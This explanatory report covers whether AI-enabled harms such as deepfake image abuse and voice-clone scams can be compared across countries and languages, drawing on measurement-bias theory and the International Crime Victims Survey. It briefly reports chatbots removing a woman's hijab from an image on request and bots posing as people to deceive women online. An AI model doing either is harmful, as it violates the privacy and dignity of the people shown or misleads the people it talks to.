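# Can harms from AI systems be measured comparably across countries and languages?

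## What is being measured, and what a comparison needs

An AI-enabled harm is an injury or loss to people in which somebody used an AI system or the system failed. Examples include a fake sexual image of a girl made by a classmate and a phone scam that uses a clone of a relative's voice. In the 2020s, UN agencies, consumer bodies and AI researchers began to publish figures on such harms, or on how readily AI models assist with them, for dozens of countries and languages. Governments, journalists and campaigners compare these figures. The comparisons are sound only if the figures have comparability, meaning that equal scores in two countries or languages stand for equal amounts of the same thing. Psychologists who used tests across cultures and criminologists who ran crime surveys in many countries worked on this problem long before it arose for AI.

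Suppose interviewers in two countries ask 1,000 children each the same question: in the past year, has anyone used AI to turn a picture of you into a sexual image? In the first country 40 children say yes, and in the second 20 do. The second number is invented, but the survey design and the higher rate come from UNICEF's statement *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026), which describes household surveys of about 1,000 internet-using children in each of 11 countries and reports a rate of 1 in 25 in some of them.

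The obvious reading is that the harm is twice as common in the first country. Several other things would produce the same gap. Children in the second country may have a narrower idea of what makes an image sexual. The translator may have picked a word that suggests film effects and not a phone app. Perhaps interviewers in the first country spoke to each child alone, while in the second a parent sat in the room. Or the children in the second country understood the question perfectly and kept quiet. The arithmetic of that last case is simple. If nobody reports a harm that did not happen, then

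reported rate = true rate × disclosure rate,

where the disclosure rate is the share of people with the experience who say so to the interviewer. A true rate of 5 per cent in both countries comes out as 4 and 2 per cent if four victims in five speak up in one country and two in five in the other. Nothing in the two reported rates distinguishes this from a real difference in harm.

### Harm, hazard, incident and risk

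The closest thing to an international vocabulary for harms from AI systems comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which draws on a review of more than 30 standards, frameworks and laws, mainly distinguishes actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. Four kinds of harm qualify: harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these, so a near miss is a hazard, not an incident. Risk combines an event's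 probability with the severity of its consequences.

*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) kept the definitions of incident and hazard and built a reporting form around them with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Countries that share these definitions may still produce counts that aren't comparable, because Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide when an incident is serious. The types of harm can also be applied differently. Psychological harm falls under health and financial loss under property, so deepfake abuse and voice-clone fraud both qualify everywhere. But damage to an election can count as disruption of infrastructure in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, and as harm to communities in others. Two governments could therefore follow the same definition and record the same event under different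 categories of harm. The definitions are deliberately loose because fewer governments would have been willing to use stricter ones, but this makes the resulting data harder to compare.

The OECD's definition of an incident is also broader than AI-enabled harm to people. It includes damage to organisations and the environment, which no survey of individuals would pick up.

### Surveys, incident databases and safety tests

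In a population survey, people answer questions about their own experience, and researchers use the answers to estimate prevalence, the share of a population that experienced a harm in a stated period. Comparing two rates requires the same period as well as the same harm. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) gives a rate of 7 per cent for Australia, Britain and the United States together, but it covers everything since respondents turned 18 and counts threats to release an image as well as making or sharing one. UNICEF's 1 in 25 refers to children and to a single year, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

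The rate a fraud survey reports can depend heavily on which act it counts. Global Anti Scam Alliance's *Global State of Scams* (2026) surveyed 58,900 adults in 42 markets and found that, in the past 12 months, 75 per cent had encountered a scam, 35 per cent had interacted with a scammer, 9 per cent had lost money and 3 per cent had reported a scam to the authorities. These figures cover all scams, with or without AI. Any of them could reasonably be used to describe how common scams are, yet the largest is 25 times the smallest. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found that 17 per cent of Americans had fallen victim to a scam, counting anyone who lost money, even if they later got it back. Comparing this with the 9 per cent in the 42-market survey cannot show that Americans are unusually likely to lose money to scams unless the two surveys cover matching periods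 and treat refunds the same way.

An incident database is a collection of reported cases, usually from news coverage. Perset and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor identified incidents and hazards from reputable media outlets, using a ranking of web traffic, with open submissions to follow. The separate AI Incident Database admits harms and near harms after human review. Both depend on a case becoming public. *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, an OECD post, opens with a woman who fell for a costly deception by a scammer posing as Brad Pitt. The same fraud by a scammer posing as an invented engineer might never reach a newspaper. Child sexual abuse is even less visible. According to UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026), victims or others reported fewer than 1 per cent of cases to police, social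 workers or helplines. A count of incidents therefore reflects a country's press and reporting system as well as its harms.

The databases are still useful. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists what institutions do with incident reports: prevent repeats, spot new risks, evaluate safety measures, and estimate risks for insurance. The first two require good accounts of individual cases but no rate, whereas insurers and anyone ranking countries need one.

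In a safety test, researchers give an AI model a fixed set of prompts and score how often its responses are unsafe. This measures potential for harm, which is closer to what the OECD calls a hazard than to what it calls an incident. An unsafe answer causes harm only if someone wants it, has access to the model, uses the answer and reaches a victim. Harm may therefore be rare in a language where the model is less safe, if few speakers of that language use the model. Safety tests also compare languages, whereas surveys compare countries. A result for Spanish applies to both Spain and Mexico, and a country with four official languages has four results.

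The two-country puzzle also arises with rates from safety tests. Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. It is usually scored by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that get the forbidden response. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these rates often don't support the conclusions people draw about which system is safer, because they measure different things or measure their target badly. They base their conditions for a meaningful comparison on inferential statistics and social science measurement theory.

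### Construct, method and item bias

That theory distinguishes the construct, which is what researchers want to measure, from the items, which are the individual survey questions or test prompts they use to measure it. Some constructs are events that an investigator could in principle verify, such as someone circulating a fake nude of a given person last year. Others are latent variables, such as a victim's distress, the public's fear of AI, or a model's readiness to help with fraud. Researchers can't observe these directly, so they infer them from the pattern of answers to several items.

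According to the psychologists van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997), in *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment*, bias arises when differences in scores do not correspond to differences in the construct being measured. Their example is a geography test that asks for the capital of Poland. The question is fair anywhere as a measure of whether pupils know that one fact, but as a measure of geographical knowledge it favours pupils who live near Poland. Van de Vijver and Tanzer classify sources of bias by where in the study they arise.

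Construct bias occurs when the construct differs between groups. Van de Vijver and Tanzer give the example of filial piety, or being a good son or daughter, which in China includes a degree of support for elderly parents that Western questionnaires leave out. Image-based abuse can raise the same problem. Suppose that in one community a fabricated picture of an unmarried woman embracing a man can put her in danger. Even a well-translated questionnaire about nude and sexual images would miss part of what people there experience as this harm. Van de Vijver and Tanzer suggest comparing only the part that the groups share and admitting that the measure is incomplete for the group with the broader construct. Another approach is to ask people what matters in their culture. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) found no validated instrument for public perceptions of AI-related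 cultural harms across countries, so it combined standardised questions with an open one about which artefacts and practices respondents consider most important in their culture.

Method bias comes from how researchers run a study, including whom they sample, what form the questions take, and who asks them and where. In one experiment that van de Vijver and Tanzer cite, Scottish and Zambian children sorted miniature models of animals and vehicles equally well, but the Scottish children did better at sorting photographs of the same models. In surveys, the interview often matters more than the materials. If interviewers ask young people face to face about soft drugs, French respondents may give more guarded answers than Dutch ones because French law is stricter, whatever either group thinks. Answers to a question about sexual images seem at least as vulnerable to this kind of bias when a parent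 is within earshot.

Differences in samples and dates can cause the same problem. UNICEF's 21-country report covers only children who use the internet, so it describes a minority of children where few are online. It also combines fieldwork from 2020–2021 in 12 countries with fieldwork from 2024–2025 in nine others. Image generators became available to the public between the two rounds, so comparing Kenya, from the earlier round, with Brazil, from the later, partly compares the technology at two different times. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of attitudes to AI in 24 country samples, has a milder version of this problem because fieldwork began in 2024 for 16 samples and in 2025 for eight. When its researchers reran their models on only the 16 earlier samples, about one coefficient in eight changed sign. Some of those changes must come from dropping a third of the countries, but it is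 impossible to tell how many from a single wave of data.

Item bias, or differential item functioning, affects a single question. An item is biased if people from different groups answer it differently even though they stand equally high on the construct. The standard example is in van de Vijver's *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence* (1998). An English test asked where a bird with webbed feet is most likely to live, and the Swedish version had "swimming feet", which gives the answer away. A translated safety test can have the same problem. If the translation of an English prompt replaces slang for a drug with the pharmacological name, it gives the model a clue that the English doesn't. The model may then refuse more often in the second language without being any safer there.

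The usual checks for item bias can miss method bias because they compare people with equal total scores. If embarrassment lowers the answers to every question by a similar amount, the totals fall too, and no single item stands out. Finding no item bias is therefore weak evidence that embarrassment has not affected the answers.

These biases depend on which groups are compared, not only on the questionnaire. A questionnaire may be biased in a comparison of Germans with Japanese but not in one of Germans with Danes. So even if a survey of image-based abuse gives comparable results across Australia, Britain and the United States, that doesn't show it would do so in Pakistan.

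Sampling error arises because researchers question only some people. It goes in no consistent direction and shrinks as the sample grows. Bias is systematic, so in principle, according to van de Vijver, one would find it again with a parallel instrument and the same people. Published margins of error cover only sampling error. Consumer Reports gives a margin of 1.91 percentage points for its 4,682 interviews. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.4 points, and the survey's margin is larger because its design and weighting reduce its precision.

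In the two-country puzzle, simple random samples would give the two-point gap a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.5 to 3.5 points. If the surveys' designs reduce precision as much as the Consumer Reports survey's does, the interval widens to roughly zero to 4. Sampling error could then account for nearly the whole gap. Interviewing 10,000 children in each country would remove most of that uncertainty, but it would not remove any bias from having a parent in the room.

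### Levels, rankings, trends and associations

How much bias is acceptable depends on what the reader wants from the comparison. The strictest requirements apply to comparing levels, such as claiming that deepfake abuse is more common in one country than another by a stated amount. For this, van de Vijver requires scalar equivalence, which means that the measure has the same unit and the same zero point in both groups. This assumes no bias at all. Celsius and Kelvin thermometers share a unit but not a zero, so they show the same change in temperature from yesterday to today but give different readings for each day. Physicists know the size of that offset, but social scientists rarely know the offset between their measures.

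A ranking needs only the order to be right. Suppose, for illustration, that in every country between 40 and 80 per cent of people who experience a harm disclose it, and that nobody reports a harm that did not happen. Differences in disclosure can then distort the ratio between two countries' rates by at most a factor of two. A country with a reported rate of 8 per cent must have a higher true rate than one with a reported rate of 3 per cent. A country with a reported rate of 4 per cent may not, because the true rates could be 5 per cent for that country and 7.5 per cent for the other. The top and bottom of a league table can therefore be informative even when the order in the middle, where reported rates are close together, is largely unreliable.

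Trends are often safer to compare than levels, because a country's error may stay the same from year to year and drop out of the comparison. Whether it drops out depends on how the change is expressed. Suppose the true rate rises from 5 to 10 per cent in both countries of the puzzle, while disclosure stays at 80 per cent in one and 40 per cent in the other. The reported rate then rises from 4 to 8 per cent in the first country and from 2 to 4 per cent in the second. The first country's rise looks twice as large in percentage points, but the ratios correctly show that the rate doubled in both. Steady disclosure is a strong assumption for a new harm, because publicity may teach people to recognise and report it as it spreads. A trend across several countries also needs the same countries in each estimate. In February 2026 UNICEF estimated that 1.2 million children had had their images turned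 into sexual deepfakes, and in September Polskie Radio reported a UNICEF figure of 1.1 million. The earlier estimate covers 11 countries and the later one nine, so the two do not show a decline.

Finally, a reader may want to compare associations between variables, such as whether abuse is more strongly linked to suicidal thoughts in one country than in another. Van de Vijver and Tanzer allow comparisons of differences within groups, such as the gap between men and women, when measures share a unit, even if they don't share a zero. Undisclosed abuse distorts these comparisons more than a constant offset does, because victims who don't disclose it are counted in the comparison group. UNICEF's 21-country report found that children who had suffered technology-facilitated exploitation were four times more likely to report suicidal thoughts or behaviour and self-harm, and that in Mexico and North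 Macedonia the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour was more than eight times higher.

Suppose one child in five in a country is a victim of abuse, and victims' average distress is eight times that of other children. Half the victims don't report the abuse but suffer just as much. Of every 100 children, 90 then report no abuse, but 10 of those 90 are victims. Their distress raises the group's average, so the ratio in the data falls to 4.5. Two countries with the same true link between abuse and distress can therefore have very different measured links, and the link will look stronger where victims find it easier to report abuse.

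## When two countries are counting the same harm

Construct equivalence, or the absence of construct bias, means that a measure captures the same thing in every group compared. It is the least demanding condition for a comparison, but if it fails, the other conditions don't matter. Whether it holds for AI-enabled harm depends largely on how researchers define the harm, which they can do in three main ways.

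An act-based definition describes what somebody did, such as sharing a fake nude picture of a person without her permission. A consequence-based definition describes what happened to the victim, such as losing money or becoming afraid to go to work. A legal definition covers whatever local law forbids. A car theft usually counts as a harm under all three, but AI-enabled harms often count under some and not others.

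### Four hard cases

Suppose a man runs a colleague's holiday photo through a nudification app, which turns pictures of clothed people into nudes. She finds the result in a group chat and assumes that he made it by hand in an image editor. She would say yes to a survey question about fake sexual images but no to one about sexual images made with AI, although the act fits that definition. A consequence-based count would include her if the picture distressed her or hurt her career, whatever tool he used. If she had never found the picture, no survey could have counted her. In *Government's response to WEC's NCII report* (2025), a letter to a justice minister, the British parliament's Women and Equalities Committee wrote that victims quite often discover an image many months after someone posted it. A question about the past year may therefore pick up an image posted two years ago and miss one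 posted last month.

The same conduct can produce very different police statistics in two countries if each forbids a different part of it. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, compared laws on sexual deepfakes of adults for Northern Ireland's legislators. In England and Wales it is an offence to create such an image without consent, or to ask someone else to. South Korea also punishes people who possess, buy, save or watch one. Australia's federal offence is transmitting the image, and having created it makes the offence more serious. A man who made such an image and kept it on his laptop would break the law in London and Seoul but not Australian federal law, though the state of Victoria criminalises production. If he posted it to 30 colleagues who all looked at it, South Korean law could apply to all 31 people.

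A fabricated picture can ruin someone without showing nudity. Sambasivan, Batool and colleagues (2019), in *They Don't Leave Us Alone Anywhere We Go*, interviewed 199 women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh and found that fully clothed photos could threaten them, whereas research in the West had reported threats from nude ones. Huang, Arora and Zarzycka (2026), in *Geographies of Hope*, cite the killing of an 18-year-old woman after a manipulated photo of her beside her boyfriend went viral. An act-based definition limited to sexual images excludes such a picture everywhere. One that covers any altered picture shared without permission includes it, along with many pictures that nobody minded. A consequence-based definition includes it only in societies where it does harm. That may be the right answer, but a low rate could then mean either fewer fakes or more tolerance of them.

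Laws also differ on what counts as an intimate image. According to the *Image-Based Abuse Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2025) from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, an intimate image can be a deepfake. It can also be a picture of a person without the religious or cultural attire she consistently wears in public, if she could reasonably expect privacy. A fake that removes a woman's niqab might therefore count, while one that leaves it on and adds a boyfriend would not. eSafety accepts that whether an image is intimate because of missing attire depends on the practices of the person and her community. Someone who shares the picture without knowing those practices doesn't breach the general prohibition, although the regulator can still order its removal. According to Techdirt's *nudification*, Minnesota's law on nudification covers images of the inner thigh, which the Australian list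 doesn't mention.

In Britain, Muslim Women's Network UK complained in its *Written Evidence to the Law Commission* that Muslim women are told far too often that the criminal law does not cover the image abuse they have suffered. SCL's *Tackling non-consensual intimate image abuse* (2025) reports that in March 2025 MPs recommended widening the legal definition of an intimate image to include "culturally intimate" images, such as one of a Muslim woman without her hijab. In December 2026 the government was still gathering views on emerging forms of abuse, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Call for evidence launched into online image abuse* (2026). If Parliament widens the definition, the number of recorded cases will probably rise even if behaviour does not change.

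Some AI products also set their limit at nudity. SmarterArticles' *Unveiled by a Prompt* (2026) describes a Guardian test in which ChatGPT and Grok removed a hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman but refused to remove a dress. Both would have passed a safety test that scored only requests for nudity.

In the third case, a man gets a phone call in which his daughter seems to say she has had an accident and needs money, and he pays. The caller used a clone of her voice, but when the man learns that she never rang, he assumes an accomplice imitated her over a bad line. He will report his loss and that someone pretended to be a relative, but not a voice clone. Fraud laws generally depend on deception and loss, not on the technology used, so the police record may not mention AI either. If the caller wanted information instead of money, the man may never learn that anything happened, and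 nobody will count the call.

When a chatbot insults a religion, the user usually knows that AI produced the words, but defining an insult is harder. Researchers would have to decide whether to include a joke about a prophet, a flat denial of a doctrine, or a summary of a hostile book, and they can't do so without taking a view on what is offensive. If they instead counted the people the words upset, the result would depend on who read them and what those readers hold sacred. Blasphemy is a crime in some countries, while the law in others protects believers from hatred but does not protect their beliefs. If nobody asked for the insult, there may be no human offender. The nearest of the OECD's four kinds of harm is harm to communities, and governments could reasonably disagree about whether it applies. These differences are one reason to write some safety tests country by country.

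### Knowing that AI was used

To report the deepfake or the phone call as an AI-enabled harm, survey respondents must know how somebody produced it, and often only the perpetrator knows that. Burglary surveys don't have this difficulty, because victims only need to know that someone took the television.

A woman can usually tell that a picture of her is fake because she knows she never posed for it, but it is harder for her to know that AI made it. Victims of other harms have less evidence. *How AI Is Exacerbating Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls* (Cerise, Lentz and colleagues, 2025), a paper for UN Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, describes bots that impersonate people on social networks and dating sites and start conversations with women who don't know they are talking to a machine. Such a woman could tell an interviewer that a man she met online had deceived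 her, but she couldn't report that he was a bot.

Errors also run the other way, since people may blame AI for something a person did by hand. Suppose that in each of two countries 5 per cent of people have had someone share a fake sexual image of them, and that all of them say so when asked. In the first country AI made 40 per cent of the images. Three-quarters of the people in those images realise this, and 5 per cent of the people in hand-edited images wrongly blame AI. The survey's rate for AI-made images is then

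5% × (0.40 × 0.75 + 0.60 × 0.05) = 1.65%.

In the second country AI made only 10 per cent of the images, but heavy news coverage has taught people to suspect it. There 80 per cent of the people in AI-made images recognise them, and 30 per cent of the others wrongly blame AI:

5% × (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 1.75%.

The true rates are 2 per cent and 0.5 per cent, so the harm is four times as common in the first country, even though its measured figure is slightly lower.

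A survey can avoid most of this by asking about the fake image without mentioning the tool that made it. The Australian regulator similarly treats photoshopped pictures and deepfakes alike, and the 42-market scam survey covered scams of every kind. But then nobody can tell how much of the harm involved AI, which is what a monitor of AI risk wants to know. It would help to ask a follow-up question about whether the respondent saw the app, whether the perpetrator admitted using it, or whether she is guessing. Researchers could then publish the rate of fake images as the comparable figure and the AI share as a range, from the cases with some evidence of AI up to all the cases in which victims suspect it.

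### What different definitions do to the numbers

A July 2023 UN Women brief reported that national estimates of the prevalence of technology-facilitated violence against women ranged from 16 to 58 per cent. *Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women*, a set of UN Women slides by Rafin, describes the same figures as the range of the available national survey data. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between countries, but UN Women points out that the surveys differ in their definitions, the periods they ask about and the populations they cover. Countries including Georgia, Morocco, Uganda and Canada have added questions on the subject to national surveys, but the questions vary. They mainly concern online sexual harassment, cyberstalking and controlling behaviour by partners. We would need each survey's questionnaire and sample to work out how much of the range comes from differences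 in women's experiences and how much from differences in the surveys.

UN Women convened 29 experts in November 2022 to agree on a common definition. Their draft covers any act that somebody carries out with digital tools, or that such tools make easier, worse or more widespread, if it causes harm or is likely to. The harm may be physical, sexual or psychological, but it may also be economic, political or social, and violations of a person's rights and freedoms count too. Whether an act is likely to cause social harm depends on the society. A fake photo of an unmarried couple would meet the definition in some villages but not in most of Stockholm. The definition can therefore include locally specific harms, but two statistical offices could apply it faithfully and count different acts. They would still need to agree on a list of acts and a period. UN Women described the definition as work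 in progress, with indicators and survey tools still to be agreed.

In 2025 Cerise and colleagues wrote that this violence was intensifying and cited the same range of 16 to 58 per cent. An unchanged range can't show an increase, though the violence may well be intensifying. They also cite a global study in which 38 per cent of women had experienced online violence and 85 per cent of women online had witnessed it against others. Huang and colleagues, citing what looks like the same survey, give 85 per cent for women who had experienced or witnessed it, with 98 per cent for the Middle East and 90 per cent for Africa. Because these figures include women who had only witnessed the violence, treating 98 per cent as the share of Middle Eastern women who had suffered it would be a serious error.

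Sambasivan and colleagues note that 14 per cent of the participants they interviewed in South Asia had suffered leaks of personal content, against 2 per cent in an American survey. The American figure covers revenge porn, meaning sexually explicit images shared without consent, while the South Asian one covers any exposure of a woman's online activity to people she didn't want to see it. The samples also differ, because the South Asian participants came through recruitment agencies, NGOs and personal contacts. Leaks may still be more common in South Asia, but these figures can't establish that.

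### How severe people think the harm is

If people everywhere ranked harms in the same order, a common list would be easier to defend. Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, in *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (2021), surveyed 1,696 Facebook users to test this, about 200 each in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam. Each person saw a random 33 of 66 kinds of harmful content. For each kind, they said how large a fine they would give the person who posted it and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers rescaled everyone's answers to the same range and averaged the two amounts. This makes currencies comparable but removes any overall difference in strictness between countries, so the study can compare how countries rank harms but not how severe they consider them overall.

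No two countries ranked the 66 kinds of content in the same order. The correlation between rankings was 0.88 for Brazil and the United States and only 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam. For 18 kinds of content, the highest and lowest national ranks were at least 33 places apart. Intimate images of adults shared without consent, the category closest to deepfake abuse, ranked relatively low in Brazil and the United States and relatively high in Egypt. Countries agreed more about the extremes, ranking content that harms children and other vulnerable people near the top and clickbait last or second to last.

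Each kind of content got only about 100 ratings per country, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that in the United States each step up the ranking adds about 3 per cent to the severity score. Differences of a few places in rank may therefore be noise, though gaps of 33 places are harder to dismiss. Severity scores also depend on how respondents are asked to answer. Americans rated child exploitation imagery about 15 times as severe as clickbait when they answered in dollars, but less than twice as severe on a five-point scale of how upsetting it was. Weighting a country's harms by severity would require choosing between these scales.

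*Online Harassment in Majority Contexts* (Schoenebeck, Batool and colleagues, 2023) measured levels of perceived harm by asking 3,993 people in 13 countries and a group of Caribbean states to imagine four kinds of online harassment. Participants rated each from 1 to 5 for psychological harm, danger, damage to family reputation and sexual harassment. Sexual photos taken and shared without permission averaged 4.20 and insults 2.93. Participants in every country rated the photos as harmful, but those outside the United States took insults and rumours more seriously than Americans did, particularly for their effect on a family's reputation. This doesn't contradict the low American rank for intimate images in the eight-country study, where they were ranked against terrorism and child abuse. Across all four kinds of harassment, the average was 3.98 in Colombia and 2.79 in the United States. Schoenebeck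 and colleagues urge substantial caution about comparing any two countries, because they recruited participants in three different ways and a country's average stoicism may affect its scores.

*Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations* (Eaton, Scott and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of these studies to AI-enabled harm. The researchers ran a pre-registered experiment with 1,925 adults, split almost equally between the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each participant saw one AI-generated nude of a woman or a man who was Black, East Asian or white. The researchers asked participants to imagine that someone had made it with an undressing app from a photo on social media and then shared it there. This removed the attribution problem, because all participants were given the same account of the image's origin.

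On a scale from 1 to 5, Americans rated the harm to the victim from the image's creation at 3.96, Britons at 4.17 and Australians at 4.19. For sharing the image, the ratings were 4.00, 4.23 and 4.22. Americans also blamed the victim more for the image's creation, at 2.58 compared with 2.26 in Britain and 2.32 in Australia. The differences in perceived harm between countries are small, a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. Across the whole sample, the gap between women (4.23) and men (3.98) was slightly larger.

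The American scores could reflect cultural differences, but they could also reflect a habit of avoiding the ends of a scale, which would pull high harm scores down and low blame scores up. The harm scale, with three questions each for creation and sharing, was also not very reliable. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently people answer related questions, was 0.61 for creation and 0.63 for sharing. The scores are also onlookers' judgments, and onlookers may be wrong about how much real victims suffer.

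### Whose list of harms

Some researchers and campaigners conclude that a universal measure is a mistake in principle. They argue that a picture's harm depends on a community's rules about the person in it. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *'Has Your Family Seen This?'*, an essay on India, describes women and queer people who find private spaces to drink, dance or express their gender because their families forbid it. A photo of someone at a meal may therefore be intimate for one person and not for another. Exposing someone with such a photo can lead to forced marriage, removal from school or fatal violence. The essay treats this exposure as the same sexual control that people exercise with nude images, and so as part of the same harm.

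On this view, whoever writes the list of harms builds their own community's rules into it. Cerise and colleagues object that the definition of an intimate image in some deepfake laws "takes a white, western lens". Huang and colleagues argue that the dominant frameworks for AI safety centre on the individual, rationality and universal rules, and sideline the collective responsibility and relational obligations found in African Ubuntu, South Asian Dharma and Confucian ethics. If so, a survey that asks individuals what happened to them would miss injuries to a family or a community.

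Jiang and colleagues make the same criticism of their own questionnaire. Its categories came from social media companies in the urban United States, and they suspect that some harms elsewhere may be impossible to describe in English. They use the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term "hermeneutic injustice" for cases where people lack the shared concepts to describe what happens to them. A measure built from one culture's list would give low figures wherever harm takes another form, and readers would mistake those figures for safety.

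The usual reply is that researchers can count the same acts even where their meaning differs. Interviewers in Lahore and Lyon can both ask whether anyone has shared an altered picture of the respondent without permission, and respondents can answer without calling it abuse or agreeing on what counts as intimate. Crime surveys use this method, though it is particularly hard to apply to sexual offences. If the list of acts is too narrow, researchers can lengthen it, for example by including pictures in which the person is clothed as well as nude ones.

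The critics' own proposals partly support this reply. The Heinrich Böll Foundation essay proposes defining the abuse as a violation of consent, privacy and autonomy, and interviewers can ask about consent in any country. Huang and colleagues call for global standards that are based on rights and still fit local culture. Deferring completely to local norms is also risky. Where neighbours hold a woman responsible for the picture, a definition based on their views could treat her as the offender. Jiang and colleagues warn against assuming that local norms or laws are ethical.

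Even when two countries count the same acts, the counts leave out severity. *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) includes scale, urgency and the victim's vulnerability among the dimensions that make one case worse than another. Two countries in which 3 per cent of women have had an altered picture shared may differ greatly in how many of those women lost a job or had to leave home. The meaning of "without your permission" also varies. In Australian law the person shown must give consent herself, expressly, voluntarily and with full information. Some respondents elsewhere may feel that a husband's or a father's permission is enough, and would answer no. Counting acts doesn't work at all for the chatbot that insults a religion, because the question would need a neutral description of the act, and there isn't one.

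For images and fraud, a workable compromise is to follow van de Vijver and Tanzer's advice and compare only what the groups share. Researchers would ask about the same list of acts in every country, ask each victim what happened afterward, and let each country add acts of its own. They could then compare rates for the shared list and publish the fuller national totals without ranking them.

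## What the International Crime Victims Survey showed

In 1989 criminologists began the International Crime Victims Survey (ICVS), which asked people in many countries about the same list of acts. It became a large test of whether one standard questionnaire can make rates of harm comparable, and its organisers published much of what went wrong.

The International Crime Victims Survey began because police figures were not comparable between countries. Van Dijk (1992), the Dutch criminologist who coordinated the project, explained in *The International Crime Survey* that police learn of most crimes from victims, and that victims in some countries are more willing to report than in others. Laws also define offences differently, and police forces classify and count them differently. In Hungary, for example, minor thefts are administrative misdemeanours, not crimes (van Dijk, Mayhew and colleagues,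 2010, *Final report on the study on crime victimisation*).

Several countries already had victim surveys, but they asked different questions in different ways. In 1987 van Dijk, Pat Mayhew of the British Home Office and Martin Killias of the University of Lausanne formed a group to design a common survey, and fifteen countries took part in the first round. By the end of the fifth round, in 2004–05, interviewers had questioned more than 300,000 people in 78 countries (van Dijk, van Kesteren and Smit, 2007, *Criminal Victimisation in International Perspective*).

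### One questionnaire for everyone

The core questionnaire covered ten common crimes: theft of a car, theft from a car, motorcycle theft, bicycle theft, burglary, attempted burglary, theft of personal property, robbery, sexual offences, and assaults or threats. Interviewers asked about them in everyday language. For burglary, they asked whether anyone had got into the respondent's home without permission and stolen or tried to steal something. Respondents answered for the whole household about burglary and vehicle crimes, and only for themselves about the others.

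Interviewers went through the whole list of crimes before asking for details of any of them. If they had asked for details after each yes, people who had suffered several crimes would soon have learned that saying no shortened the interview. Interviewers also asked first about the past five years, and only then about when each crime happened. People tend to remember events as more recent than they were, which survey researchers call telescoping, so a respondent asked only about last year may include a burglary from three years ago. The published rates mostly give prevalence over the last full calendar year.

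Most national samples had about 2,000 people aged 16 or over, and most city samples had about 800. In 24 of the 30 countries with national surveys in 2004–05, interviewers worked by telephone. In the others, including Japan, Poland, Estonia and Bulgaria, they met respondents in person. They also did so in developing countries, where most surveys covered only the capital or another large city. UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, says that concentrating face-to-face surveys in such cities makes them more comparable. This helps in comparing Maputo with Lisbon but not with Portugal as a whole, because victimization rates in the main cities of developed countries were about a quarter higher than national rates.

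*The International Crime Victims Survey* (van Dijk, 2010) reports that the questionnaire exists in thirty or more languages. The founders oversaw the first versions in the main European languages, but in later rounds they left translation to the experts running each national survey.

The organisers also allowed some local additions. Alvazzi del Frate and van Kesteren (2002), in *The ICVS in the developing world*, describe an African version with questions on car hijacking and livestock theft. In the five African countries with data, a quarter of the households surveyed owned livestock, and 12 per cent of the owners had lost an animal to thieves in the past year. A questionnaire based only on European experience would have missed this. But Zvekić (1996), in *The International Crime (Victim) Survey*, saw a tension between standardising the survey and respecting cultural differences, and warned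 about the limits of interpreting its results across cultures.

### Which crimes compared well

About 16 per cent of people in the 30 countries had experienced at least one of the ten crimes in the year before the 2004–05 round. Ireland, England and Wales, New Zealand and Iceland had the highest rates, and Spain, Japan, Hungary and Portugal the lowest.

Newspapers like this overall rate best, but it is the least informative figure because it counts a stolen bicycle and an armed robbery equally. In the first round, the Netherlands came out as a high-crime country partly because Dutch people own many bicycles and many of them are stolen. Van Dijk and his co-authors at one stage decided not to publish an overall rate. They changed their minds because they expected journalists to add up the separate rates themselves and count some victims twice.

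The rate for a single crime depends on which households it covers. Among car-owning households, 5.0 per cent in four Mozambican cities and 5.4 per cent in Buenos Aires had a car stolen in the past year, so owners ran nearly the same risk. But only 20 per cent of the Mozambican households had a car, compared with 57 per cent in Buenos Aires, so the rates among all households were about 1 and 3 per cent. Both comparisons are sound, but the rate among owners measures their risk, while the rate among all households measures how much car theft a city has to deal with. Researchers measuring online abuse must likewise choose whether to count only internet users or the whole population.

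To check the survey, the organisers compared its ranking of countries in 1989 with Interpol's ranking from police figures. They used rank correlations, which equal 1 when two lists have the same order and are near 0 when the orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.83 for car theft, 0.53 for burglary, 0.29 for sexual incidents and 0.22 for assault.

Counting only the crimes that victims said they had reported to the police raised the correlation between survey rates and police figures to 0.72 for assault and 0.81 for sexual incidents. Much of the disagreement between the two sources therefore came from differences in how readily victims went to the police. The 2004–05 results confirmed this pattern and showed that recent trends in police figures and survey rates were either unrelated or opposite.

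Car theft compares well because people know whether their car has been stolen and rarely feel ashamed of it. Nearly all victims also tell the police, often because insurers require it. The improved correlation for sexual incidents is less reassuring than it looks, because a woman who hides an assault from the police may well hide it from an interviewer too. Her assault would then be missing from both sources, and they would still agree.

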